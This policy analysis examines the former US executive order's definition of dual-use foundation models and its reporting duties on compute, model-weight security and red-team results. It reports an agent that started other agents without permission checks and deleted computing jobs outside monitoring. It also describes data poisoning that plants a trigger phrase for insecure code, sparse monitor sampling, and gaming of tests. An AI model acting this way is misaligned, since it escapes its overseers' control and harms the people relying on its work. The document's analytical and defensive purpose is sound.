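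A newer model can use less training computation than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5, released in 2025, would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue OpenAI's earlier pattern of growth. OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. On those figures, GPT-5 would have been below the reporting threshold. Epoch AI adds that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more computation in total than developing its predecessor, but experiments on other models would not count towards GPT-5's own training.

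Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It projected more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gave a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028 and a 95th percentile of 148. Both forecasts count models rather than companies that would have to report. One company may train several such models, and some developers are outside the United States. Epoch AI counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions once, so its figures may understate the number of training runs.

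Computing capacity has grown quickly too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. Those figures cover all the chips the company used, so they do not show how many clusters met the order's conditions. But a single site can now far exceed the speed threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, which at their theoretical maximum could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours.

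## Whether the definition caught the right systems

Section 3(k) defined dual-use foundation models by the danger they posed, while the technical conditions were based on a count of arithmetic operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, treats computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. It also interprets the interim conditions as determining who had to report, so some of the objections below apply to the definition but not to the threshold.

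### Too broad: models that someone could modify

The complaint about breadth concerns the words "could be easily modified". It has four steps:

1. A model qualifies if someone could easily make it good at dangerous tasks, even if it is bad at them now.
2. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, for far less than it costs to train one.
3. The definition sets no baseline, so a model's performance may count as high even where a search engine would do as well.
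4. Almost every large, capable open-weight model therefore qualifies.

NTIA accepted the point about modification in its 2024 study of open weights. The agency also labelled Mixtral 8x7B a dual-use foundation model without evidence of any particular danger, which suggests that the definition could be read broadly. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computation thresholds could burden open-source projects and still miss high-performing models.

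The argument gives too little support for the step from "modifiable" to "modifiable into something dangerous". Although it takes little effort to get a model to answer questions it used to refuse, teaching it virology it never learned takes data and expertise, so the word "easily" in the definition ought to exclude many such cases.

A better reply is to count only the risk that a model adds, which NTIA called marginal risk. In considering whether the government should restrict open weights, the agency counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

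- the risk is greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them private;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

Suppose a company publishes a model that can explain how nerve agents affect the body. If any pharmacology textbook explains this equally well, the model adds no marginal risk. A model that could correct the mistakes in a beginner's failed synthesis from photographs would add some, unless people could already download another model that did the same.

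NTIA received 332 public comments, and commenters generally agreed with this approach. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended monitoring instead, including tracking how long open models take to match the best private ones.

Judging each release by the risk it adds to what is already public narrows the definition considerably, but it can miss danger that builds up gradually. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, none adds much risk, yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. NTIA partly anticipated this by warning that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. It also acknowledged that evidence of danger might appear only after a release, when nobody can recall the weights. This is a reason to hear from developers early,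 even about models that turn out to be harmless. Filing a report also burdens a company much less than a ban on publishing, so a definition that only triggers reports can reasonably be broader.

In practice, the threshold removed most of the burden that worried Omaar. BIS expected at most 15 companies, all well resourced, to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters, and a volunteer project could not have paid for 10^26 operations. Omaar's objection is a sound criticism of the wording, but it is hard to name a small open-source developer whom the scheme would have hurt.

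### Too narrow: small and specialised models

The opposite objection is that a small model trained on one subject can be excellent at a dangerous task, but section 3(k) covered only models with tens of billions of parameters that were trained on broad data. NTIA had to work within this definition but conceded much of the objection. It observed that parameter count may not reflect performance, especially for models that generate images or video, and that better training methods let models with fewer than 10 billion parameters match older, larger ones. It also wanted sufficiently capable biological design tools "of any scale" discussed alongside dual-use foundation models.

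GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes these tools as systems built on biological data, such as genetic sequences, to support research and engineering. Some predict protein structures, and others help design new biological agents, including viruses. Most are small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models, most with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.

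The order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, only partly compensated for this. The table applies that threshold to six models and follows NTIA in reading the size requirement as 10 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* provides the figures for xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model, and for Meta's ESM2-15B and Galactica-120B. The figures for ESM3, another protein model, come from Biohub's *ESM3*. Those for Evo and Evo 2, which were trained on DNA, come from applying the usual formula to the training data sizes in Arc Institute's *Evo* (2024) and *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

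| Model | Main training data | Parameters | Training operations | Large enough for 3(k)? | Over the biological threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | DNA | 7 billion | about 1.3 × 10^22 | No | No |
| ESM2-15B | Proteins | 15 billion | 10^22 to 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 40 billion | about 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | over 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
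| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 100 billion | about 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Galactica-120B | Text, some biology | 120 billion | over 10^23 | Yes | No |

The three models over the biological threshold also meet the size requirement in section 3(k)'s definition. But, like the hypothetical protein model, they may not meet its requirements for broad training data and applicability across a wide range of contexts, so the 10^23 condition fits them much better than the definition does.

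Evo falls below both limits, but King, Driscoll and colleagues used it to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, reports that laboratory tests of the designs yielded 16 working viruses. According to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*, they used fine-tuned versions of both Evo and Evo 2, and anyone can download these versions.

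The experiment shows that a model below both limits was useful for designing whole viral genomes, so falling below them is not a reliable sign that a model lacks such abilities. It cannot establish that a similar model could design a virus dangerous to people. The researchers were specialists with a laboratory, they worked from a virus that infects *E. coli* bacteria, and Evo 2's developers had left certain viral sequences out of its training data.

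The best defence of the size requirement is that a lower one would have caught mostly harmless academic work. Universities produced most of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue, and a report on how a laboratory protects its weights is of little use if the laboratory publishes them. The order also addressed the danger at a later stage, by telling agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

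That defence is weaker for the 10^23 threshold. Epoch AI found that the availability and quality of data seem to limit biological models more than computation does, so the threshold was based on the less important input. *AI and Biosecurity* (2024) proposed that regulations first cover models trained with very large amounts of computation on very large quantities of biological data, as well as models that used less computation but learned from especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. A small model trained on unpublished experiments about how viruses spread could be covered under the proposal, but not under the order.

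The word "primarily" left another gap. Galactica used more than 10^23 operations, but biology was only a minority of its training data. Epoch AI describes a larger hypothetical model, trained with 10^25 operations on about ten trillion tokens. Even if its developer included all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in the main public databases, the data would not be primarily biological. The model could match smaller biological models that had to be reported, without having to be reported itself.

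European rules have a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law for Now* points out that a biological model can exceed the European figure of 10^23 operations and still fall outside the general-purpose category because it does not generate language, images or video.

### Circular: a test that comes after the report

Section 3(k) made the category depend on what a model could do, but section 4.2 required reports from companies that were still planning their training. *Legal Considerations* notes that nobody can generally measure a model's capabilities until after training. The two provisions therefore seem to require a company to know the result of its training before it can decide whether it has to report that training. The paper concludes only that a definition based on capabilities suits rules that apply between training and release.

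The order covered "potential" dual-use foundation models and identified them by the computation used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. Caputo (2025) explains that scaling laws, the regular relationships between training resources such as computation and model performance, also roughly predict what a training run will produce. Governments can then prepare for the risks and concentrate on the few companies able to pay for the largest runs.

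The prediction is only rough, however. Scaling laws forecast a language model's average error in predicting the next word much better than they forecast a particular skill, such as breaking into a web browser. For example, Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model announced in April 2026, to attack software, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Officials could have inferred from an estimate of the model's training computation that a stronger model was coming, but not that it would be unusually good at attacking software.

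Such a warning may be enough for a reporting duty, since the government needs only a reason to look more closely. *Legal Considerations* interprets the 10^26 threshold partly as a warning of this kind. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the threshold would go significantly beyond what was known.

A law could also define the category directly by how little officials know about a model. *Legal Considerations* compares this with the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a company needs permission to manufacture a "new" chemical, meaning one that is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. An AI model would leave the category once regulators understood it well enough. Somebody would still have to decide how much understanding was enough, and before a model was trained, the regulator would probably have to rely on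 something measurable, such as computation.

Relying on computation avoids the circularity, but someone has to keep the threshold up to date. In the 1990s, for example, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit. The Clinton administration raised the limit repeatedly, but eventually the measure became obsolete. *Legal Considerations* calls the resulting controls ineffective at best for several years. The order required the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, which reduced this risk but did not remove it.

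Caputo doubted in 2025 that computation would remain a good guide, because of growing evidence that developers were moving away from ever-larger first stages of training. Later evidence partly conflicts with this. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected that larger or better first-stage training was a substantial cause of the gains in Mythos and in a new OpenAI model. Computation was probably still a useful guide to the largest models in 2026, even if it had become less useful for smaller ones.

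### The wrong unit: systems and developers

The order defines red-teaming as the testing of AI systems, but section 3(k), which defines dual-use foundation models, covers only the models themselves. If an attack succeeds because someone has given a model the right tools and a way to check its own work, examining the model alone will underestimate the danger.

Stanislav Fort, chief scientist at the security company AISLE, concluded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". AISLE has an interest in that conclusion, since it runs such a system. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to smaller or cheaper models. All eight models tested on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token. Results varied on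 a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One model worked out the full chain of reasoning, while another called the code "robust".

Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show open models discovering and exploiting the flaw on their own. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that Fort's models received detailed context, including where to look and hints about the problem, and that much of the work is finding the right place in a large program. Fort later gave six models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Only one recognised it as safe in all three attempts, and three reported a flaw every time.

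Anthropic's comparison is better evidence of how much the model contributed. Carlini and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment. Because the task was the same, the change of model probably accounts for most of the improvement.

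Regulating models is also practical because one set of weights can go into thousands of systems, many of which do not exist when the developer finishes training. A regulator can't test them all, but it can ask the developer to test the model with good tools attached. This keeps the model as the unit of regulation and addresses much of the objection.

A second version of the objection is that the law should regulate companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes on the most advanced AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Under the order, a company could have trained ten models with 8 × 10^25 operations each, or 8 × 10^26 in total, without any of them crossing the threshold. Some risks also come from the company as a whole. For instance, weak protection against hackers endangers all the model weights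 on its computers.

Deciding which developers to cover is difficult. A test based on research spending would be easy to apply and hard to avoid by splitting up training runs, but it would miss a small company with one dangerous model and cover a rich company whose models were all harmless. Like computation, spending is a proxy for risk, and arguably a less direct one.

The choice is also less stark than it sounds, because the order already placed its duty on companies and used models to decide which companies had to report. Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report, whatever they trained, so officials would have had some information about the company with ten smaller models if it owned a large enough cluster.

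In 2026, Lawfare published a design for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind "all frontier AI developers", subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. This scheme would still need a definition of a frontier developer, and existing laws have not settled on one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international frameworks largely agree on what developers should do, such as assessing risks and publishing information, but differ on what to govern.

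### Claude Opus 4 and the biological findings of 2025

Trump revoked the order before developers reported their most serious findings, so the later cases show only what it would have covered if it had stayed in force with its interim conditions.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, but it could not rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, which combined a model with a web browser and other tools.

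Claude Opus 4 was a large general model, so whether it met section 3(k) depends on the fifth requirement, dangerous performance. A developer's failure to rule out a dangerous ability is weaker evidence of that ability than a demonstration. The reporting duty fit this case better because it covered potential dual-use foundation models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training Claude Opus 4 took more than 10^26 operations, so Anthropic would probably, but not certainly, have had to report the model.

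ChatGPT agent is harder to classify. OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used to train the model, and Section 3(k) would have applied only to the model, although the product's abilities also came from its tools.

Neither precaution proves that an amateur could have made a weapon. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, notes that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability. A security researcher can run an exploit to see whether it works, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent test with a pathogen. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether the definition set the right standard of danger, but better evidence that companies had to make decisions before they knew whether a model met that standard.

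### Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview fits the definition much more clearly. It is a general-purpose language model, and although Anthropic has not disclosed its size, it almost certainly has well above tens of billions of parameters. Its abilities match the order's second example of danger, the automatic discovery and exploitation of software flaws across a wide range of targets. Carlini and colleagues report that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

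In another test, the team ran models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Mythos Preview gained full control of a program's execution in ten cases, all in fully patched software, while Opus 4.6 never did. The ability was also fairly cheap to use. A thousand runs searching OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic explained its caution mainly by pointing to the exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine small footholds into complete attacks. Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model to selected partners for defensive work.

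Mythos Preview would probably have crossed the computation threshold too, but the evidence is weaker. Greenblatt speculated that its training took around 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a similar estimate based on hardware. A group of chips with a theoretical speed of 4 × 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for three months, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Both are informal estimates based on the computing power Anthropic probably had. The model would fall below the threshold only if they were too high by a factor of ten or more.

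Anthropic would therefore have had to tell the Commerce Department about Mythos Preview while planning to train it, months before the announcement. That report could not have described the model's main danger, its skill at building exploits, because Opus 4.6 almost never built a working exploit without human help and Mythos Preview's skill was a by-product of other improvements. Officials would have known that a very large model was coming, and might have learned about its cyber abilities from later test results.

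Much of the evidence about Mythos Preview comes from its developer, Anthropic. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired in April 2026, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not check them. Contractors did review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could take over entire simulated corporate networks that were small and weakly defended.

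Sceptics also argue, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, that the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe even though the model equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right about the benchmarks, GPT-5.5 may have met section 3(k) as well. A serious risk need not lead to harm, so the absence of a catastrophe does not count against the definition.

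One clear match also cannot show that 10^26 was the right threshold. xAI's Grok-3 had crossed it fourteen months earlier and prompted no comparable effort to repair software worldwide. Still, the order gave companies a published number to check their models against. By 2026, by contrast, the advocacy group ARI complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevented releases of advanced models on "unspecified criteria".

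### Small and distilled models

Most of the models in Fort's experiment are large enough for the definition. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token, but it contains about 20 billion, and the order counted all the parameters in a model. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B are larger still. On Fort's evidence alone, however, the definition would not have covered these models, because it also required dangerous performance. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that someone else has selected is useful to an attacker, but it falls well short of automatically finding and exploiting flaws across many targets.

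The threshold would have missed them by a wide margin. Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for each token, so to reach 10^26 operations Google would have needed about 540 trillion tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 31 billion) ≈ 5.4 × 10^14

The order's computation threshold was more than 36 times the number of operations DeepSeek-V3's developers used to train it. If someone used such a model to build a system that could carry out complete attacks, the threshold would not reveal it.

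Specialised security models can be smaller still. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* describes a family of IBM models with 4 to 20 billion parameters that matched or surpassed leading general models on security benchmarks. The smallest came second in a test of matching bug reports to the type of weakness involved. It has too few parameters to meet section 3(k)'s definition, but the test measured a defensive skill, so the result is not evidence that the definition missed a dangerous model.

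Distillation is a more serious problem for the threshold. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the computation. In January 2025, DeepSeek published six students of its R1 model, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Three had fewer than 10 billion, so they fell outside the definition as NTIA read it. The other three were large enough, but would have met the definition only if they also performed well at dangerous tasks.

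Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of the teacher's answers. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the threshold. The company would have to report the teacher, but if a different company trained the student, it would probably have nothing to report, even if the student could do most of the same dangerous things.

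*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the teacher in the student's total, as the European Commission had also recommended. It warns that narrower methods, such as leaving out discarded branches of training, would let developers hide substantial parts of their work from oversight. Counting the teacher would put the student in this example above the threshold, but it would do the same for a weak student that had learned only to summarise emails. Also, a company using another developer's model as a teacher often could not calculate the total, because the other developer had never published its compute figures.

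## Reports on training plans and on the ownership and security of model weights

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order lists three subjects for developers' reports: (A) current and planned training, (B) the ownership, possession and protection of model weights, and (C) red-teaming results.

Under item A, a company described how it prevented tampering with a model during training, and under item B, how it prevented theft of the weights. These are separate attacks, because someone can corrupt the training data without seeing the weights, or copy the weights without changing the model.

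### Item A: training plans and the training process

In the Federal Register text, item A covers the protections that "assure the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". The order does not define "integrity" or "sophisticated". In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without permission.

Training data are hard to protect because much of the data comes from outside the company. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), notes that developers often scrape data from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers. An attacker could, for example, publish thousands of web pages in which a rare phrase always comes just before insecure code. A model trained on those pages may learn to write insecure code whenever the phrase appears. The developer's tests would probably never include the phrase, so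 the model would pass them.

An attacker could also tamper with the software that runs the training, some of which usually comes from outside the company. Someone with physical access could attack the hardware directly. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Insiders may not need to break in, because their jobs can include editing the data or the code. By 2026, developers had to consider AI agents as well as employees. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophe includes planting backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of future models.

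Agents can also do damage by mistake. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own account, a company employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

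A useful answer under item A would therefore have covered at least:

- the planned model's purpose and size, the expected training computation, and the start and finish dates;
- where the training would take place and who ran the machines;
- where the data came from and how the company checked them for tampering;
- which people and AI agents could change the data, the code or saved copies of the model, and who approved the changes;
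- how much of this activity the company monitored, and what the monitoring had caught.

A report on monitoring needs to state how much activity is checked, because a company can truthfully say it monitors its internal AI use while checking very little of it. One of Anthropic's monitors, for example, checked 25% of the significant actions by common coding agents but 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

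Officials could not easily have learned about training plans from public sources. Outsiders can photograph a data centre and estimate how many chips it holds, but they cannot see which model the chips are training. Some models are never released to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal-only model somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, as thezvi describes. The public learned of it from the company's own report, after the model existed. Under item A, officials would have heard earlier if the planned training exceeded the computation threshold.

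The government also had an industrial reason to collect the plans. In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, BIS explained that it needed to know how many American companies were developing such models so that it could judge whether to stimulate more development.

Officials would have gained less from the descriptions of security, because section 4.2 provided no way to check them. Even an honest company could have reported sound procedures for a training run that an attacker had already corrupted, because a developer may not notice that someone has poisoned its data.

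### Item B: ownership and possession

The order defines model weights but not "ownership" or "possession". In ordinary usage, the owner has the right to decide who may use the weights, and anyone who holds a copy possesses them. People often possess weights they don't own, because weights are computer files and many people can hold identical copies.

| Case | Likely owner | Who possesses the weights | Difficulty for the report |
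|---|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps its model on a cloud company's machines | The developer | The developer and arguably the cloud company | The cloud company controls the disks but may be unable to decrypt the files |
| A bank runs a private copy on its own servers | The developer, which licenses the copy to the bank | The developer and the bank | The copy is only as safe as the bank's security |
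| Two companies train a model through a joint venture | Whoever the contract names | Each partner that has a copy | The partners may give different answers |
| A thief copies the weights | The developer | The developer and the thief | The developer may not know about the theft |
| A developer posts the weights online | Usually still the developer | Everyone who has downloaded them | Nobody can list the holders |

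In the cloud case, the developer had to report under item B and a cloud company that only stored the files did not, because the duty applied to companies developing models. A customer who sends questions to a model over the internet does not possess the weights, which stay on the provider's machines. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI gave this as a reason for offering its most capable models to third parties only through an online interface.

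Item B covers the measures "taken to protect those model weights" but doesn't specify who takes them, which leaves unclear whether a developer must report the bank's measures for the private copy. Including them makes the most sense, because otherwise a developer could describe its own well-guarded copy and leave out a weaker one elsewhere. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the routes an attacker might use. Such copies can exist inside a developer too. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, notes that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

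The government needed to know both who owned the model weights and who possessed them. In a joint venture, a foreign investor might own half of a model without having access to its weights, so an official worried about foreign control would look first at ownership. The same official would look first at possession if an American company owned all of a model but kept a copy in a foreign data centre.

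A company could report only the copies of its model weights that it knew about, so its list of who held them could have been missing anyone who had stolen a copy. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers, such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years.

People can also misuse a model without possessing its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at outside data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for its models. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The incident exposed a weakness in Anthropic's controls, but it would not have changed the company's answer about who possessed the weights.

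RAND points out that protecting particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the weights are public. It counts at least one known leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases involving Meta in 2023 and Mistral AI in 2024. For a model whose weights are already online, the most useful answer would include which version became public, when, and whether the developer released it deliberately. Item B would still have mattered before publication and for any version the developer kept private.

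### Why theft matters

A thief gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs far less. RAND puts the cost of the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens:

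$78 million ÷ $0.005 × 1,000 = 15.6 trillion tokens

A thief who steals the weights also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, partly because an attacker might work it out from the weights' structure. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or cut off the thief's access to it. As with an open-weight release, the added risk depends on which models people can already download.

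The size of the weight files helps defenders somewhat. A two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second. Limiting outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second would stretch the transfer to 23 days and leave much more time to notice it, but would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Item B did not cover distillation, which copies a model's abilities by using its answers, without possessing its weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Item B did not mention research methods either. A later RAND report treats these as a separate security problem and finds them far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across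 code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### RAND's five security levels

A list of security measures does not show how strong the protection is. RAND's 2024 report offers a scale that rates protection by which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
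| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 methods of attack, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. It scored each method's feasibility for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it counters. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two stronger classes, so only developers aiming for level 4 or 5 needed specific defences against them.

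The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states, so the boundary between levels 3 and 4 is probably less certain than the one between levels 1 and 2. A single level can also hide weaknesses in a company's security, since a company with excellent defences against hackers may still be vulnerable to a bribed employee.

RAND's scale does not cover the main concern of item A, because RAND considered only the theft, copying and imitation of weights and left out poisoned training data. A company could therefore reach a high level on the scale and still train a corrupted model.

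### How developers measure up

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

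The exact level is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic has admitted the main weakness. Its August 2026 risk report covers protections under its AI Safety Level 3, which belongs to a different scale from RAND's. These protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and says no leading developer can stop them. RAND's level 3 does include insiders, so Anthropic's description is consistent with a rating slightly below that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, similarly rates leading AI companies at roughly level 3.

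Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to become harder. Developers keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and better models attract more capable thieves. Stricter customer checks and measures that make distillation harder also give anyone who wants unrestricted use of a model more reason to steal its weights.

### What officials could have learned from item B

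When Biden signed the order, the public knew little about how AI companies guarded their weights. Anthropic has since published much more, and in May 2025 it released a report on its stricter safeguards with sections on likely attackers, the assets at risk, access controls, monitoring and audits. A company answering item B could have used the same headings.

Even these publications leave gaps that a confidential report could fill. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not disclose which six. Under item B, officials could have asked for those caveats and for a list of every outside organisation that held a copy of the weights. They could also have compared answers from several companies to identify any supplier the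 companies all depended on, which no company could have discovered from its own records. Reports describing weaknesses in such detail would have needed careful protection.

BIS planned to use the answers to judge which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence. A company's description of its own security measures is weaker evidence of this than a test of them. According to Anthropic, RAND's recent reviews were independent, but the reviewers had no internal access. An inspection with internal access would have provided stronger evidence than either, but section 4.2 did not require one.

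### Disclosure without a minimum standard

Item B required companies to report how they protected their model weights but set no minimum standard, so a company with weak security would have complied by reporting it. The order directed NIST to write guidance on secure development practices for dual-use foundation models, but section 4.2 did not require companies to follow it. BIS's proposed rule repeated the order's wording on security and added no minimum standard.

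In 2023, the government would have struggled to write a good minimum standard for securing model weights. RAND had published only an interim report on protecting them, and the first version of a detailed standard for RAND's highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, did not appear until 2026. If the order had required protection against the most capable states, probably no leading developer could have complied. Requiring companies to disclose their measures first was a reasonable way to find out what minimum would be realistic. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, now argues that the government should require AI companies to do more.

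The order also set no deadline for reporting a theft. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the legal definition of a "critical safety incident" include the theft of a model's weights and malicious changes to them. Section 4.2 of the order had no such category. Under BIS's proposed quarterly schedule, a company that discovered a theft on 1 June would not have owed its next notice until 15 July. It would then have had 30 days to answer the questions BIS sent in reply, so officials might not have learned of the theft until mid-August.

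## Reports on red-team results

Item C of section 4.2(a)(i) concerned what companies learned by testing their models for dangerous behaviour. In the Federal Register text, it required a developer to report two things:

- how any dual-use foundation model it had developed performed in relevant red-team tests based on NIST's guidance;
- what measures it had taken "to meet safety objectives", such as changes that improved the model's performance in those tests or made it more secure.

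Reporting had to start months before NIST's guidance was due, so until the guidance existed, the order required companies to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

The order does not define "safety objectives", so each company could choose its own. It is also unclear what counts as improving a model's performance in a test. A developer might teach the model to refuse a whole class of dangerous requests, or only the specific questions in the test. Either change raises the score, but a model that has only memorised the test may still answer a reworded question.

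Companies could also have disputed which tests counted as red-teaming. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines on misuse distinguish measuring what a model can do from "red-teaming", meaning attempts to get past the model's safeguards. A company could have used that distinction to withhold a model's results on a biology exam. But the order defines red-teaming more broadly, to include structured testing for risks of misuse. Most items on the interim list are also abilities, so the rule would have achieved little if it had excluded tests of ability.

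### What tests of the four subjects measure

The red-team results on biological weapons concerned whether a model lowers barriers for "non-state actors" who want to develop, acquire or use such weapons. Section 3(k) refers to non-experts instead. A non-state actor can be an expert, such as a terrorist with a doctorate in virology, so tests on amateurs alone would not cover the whole subject.

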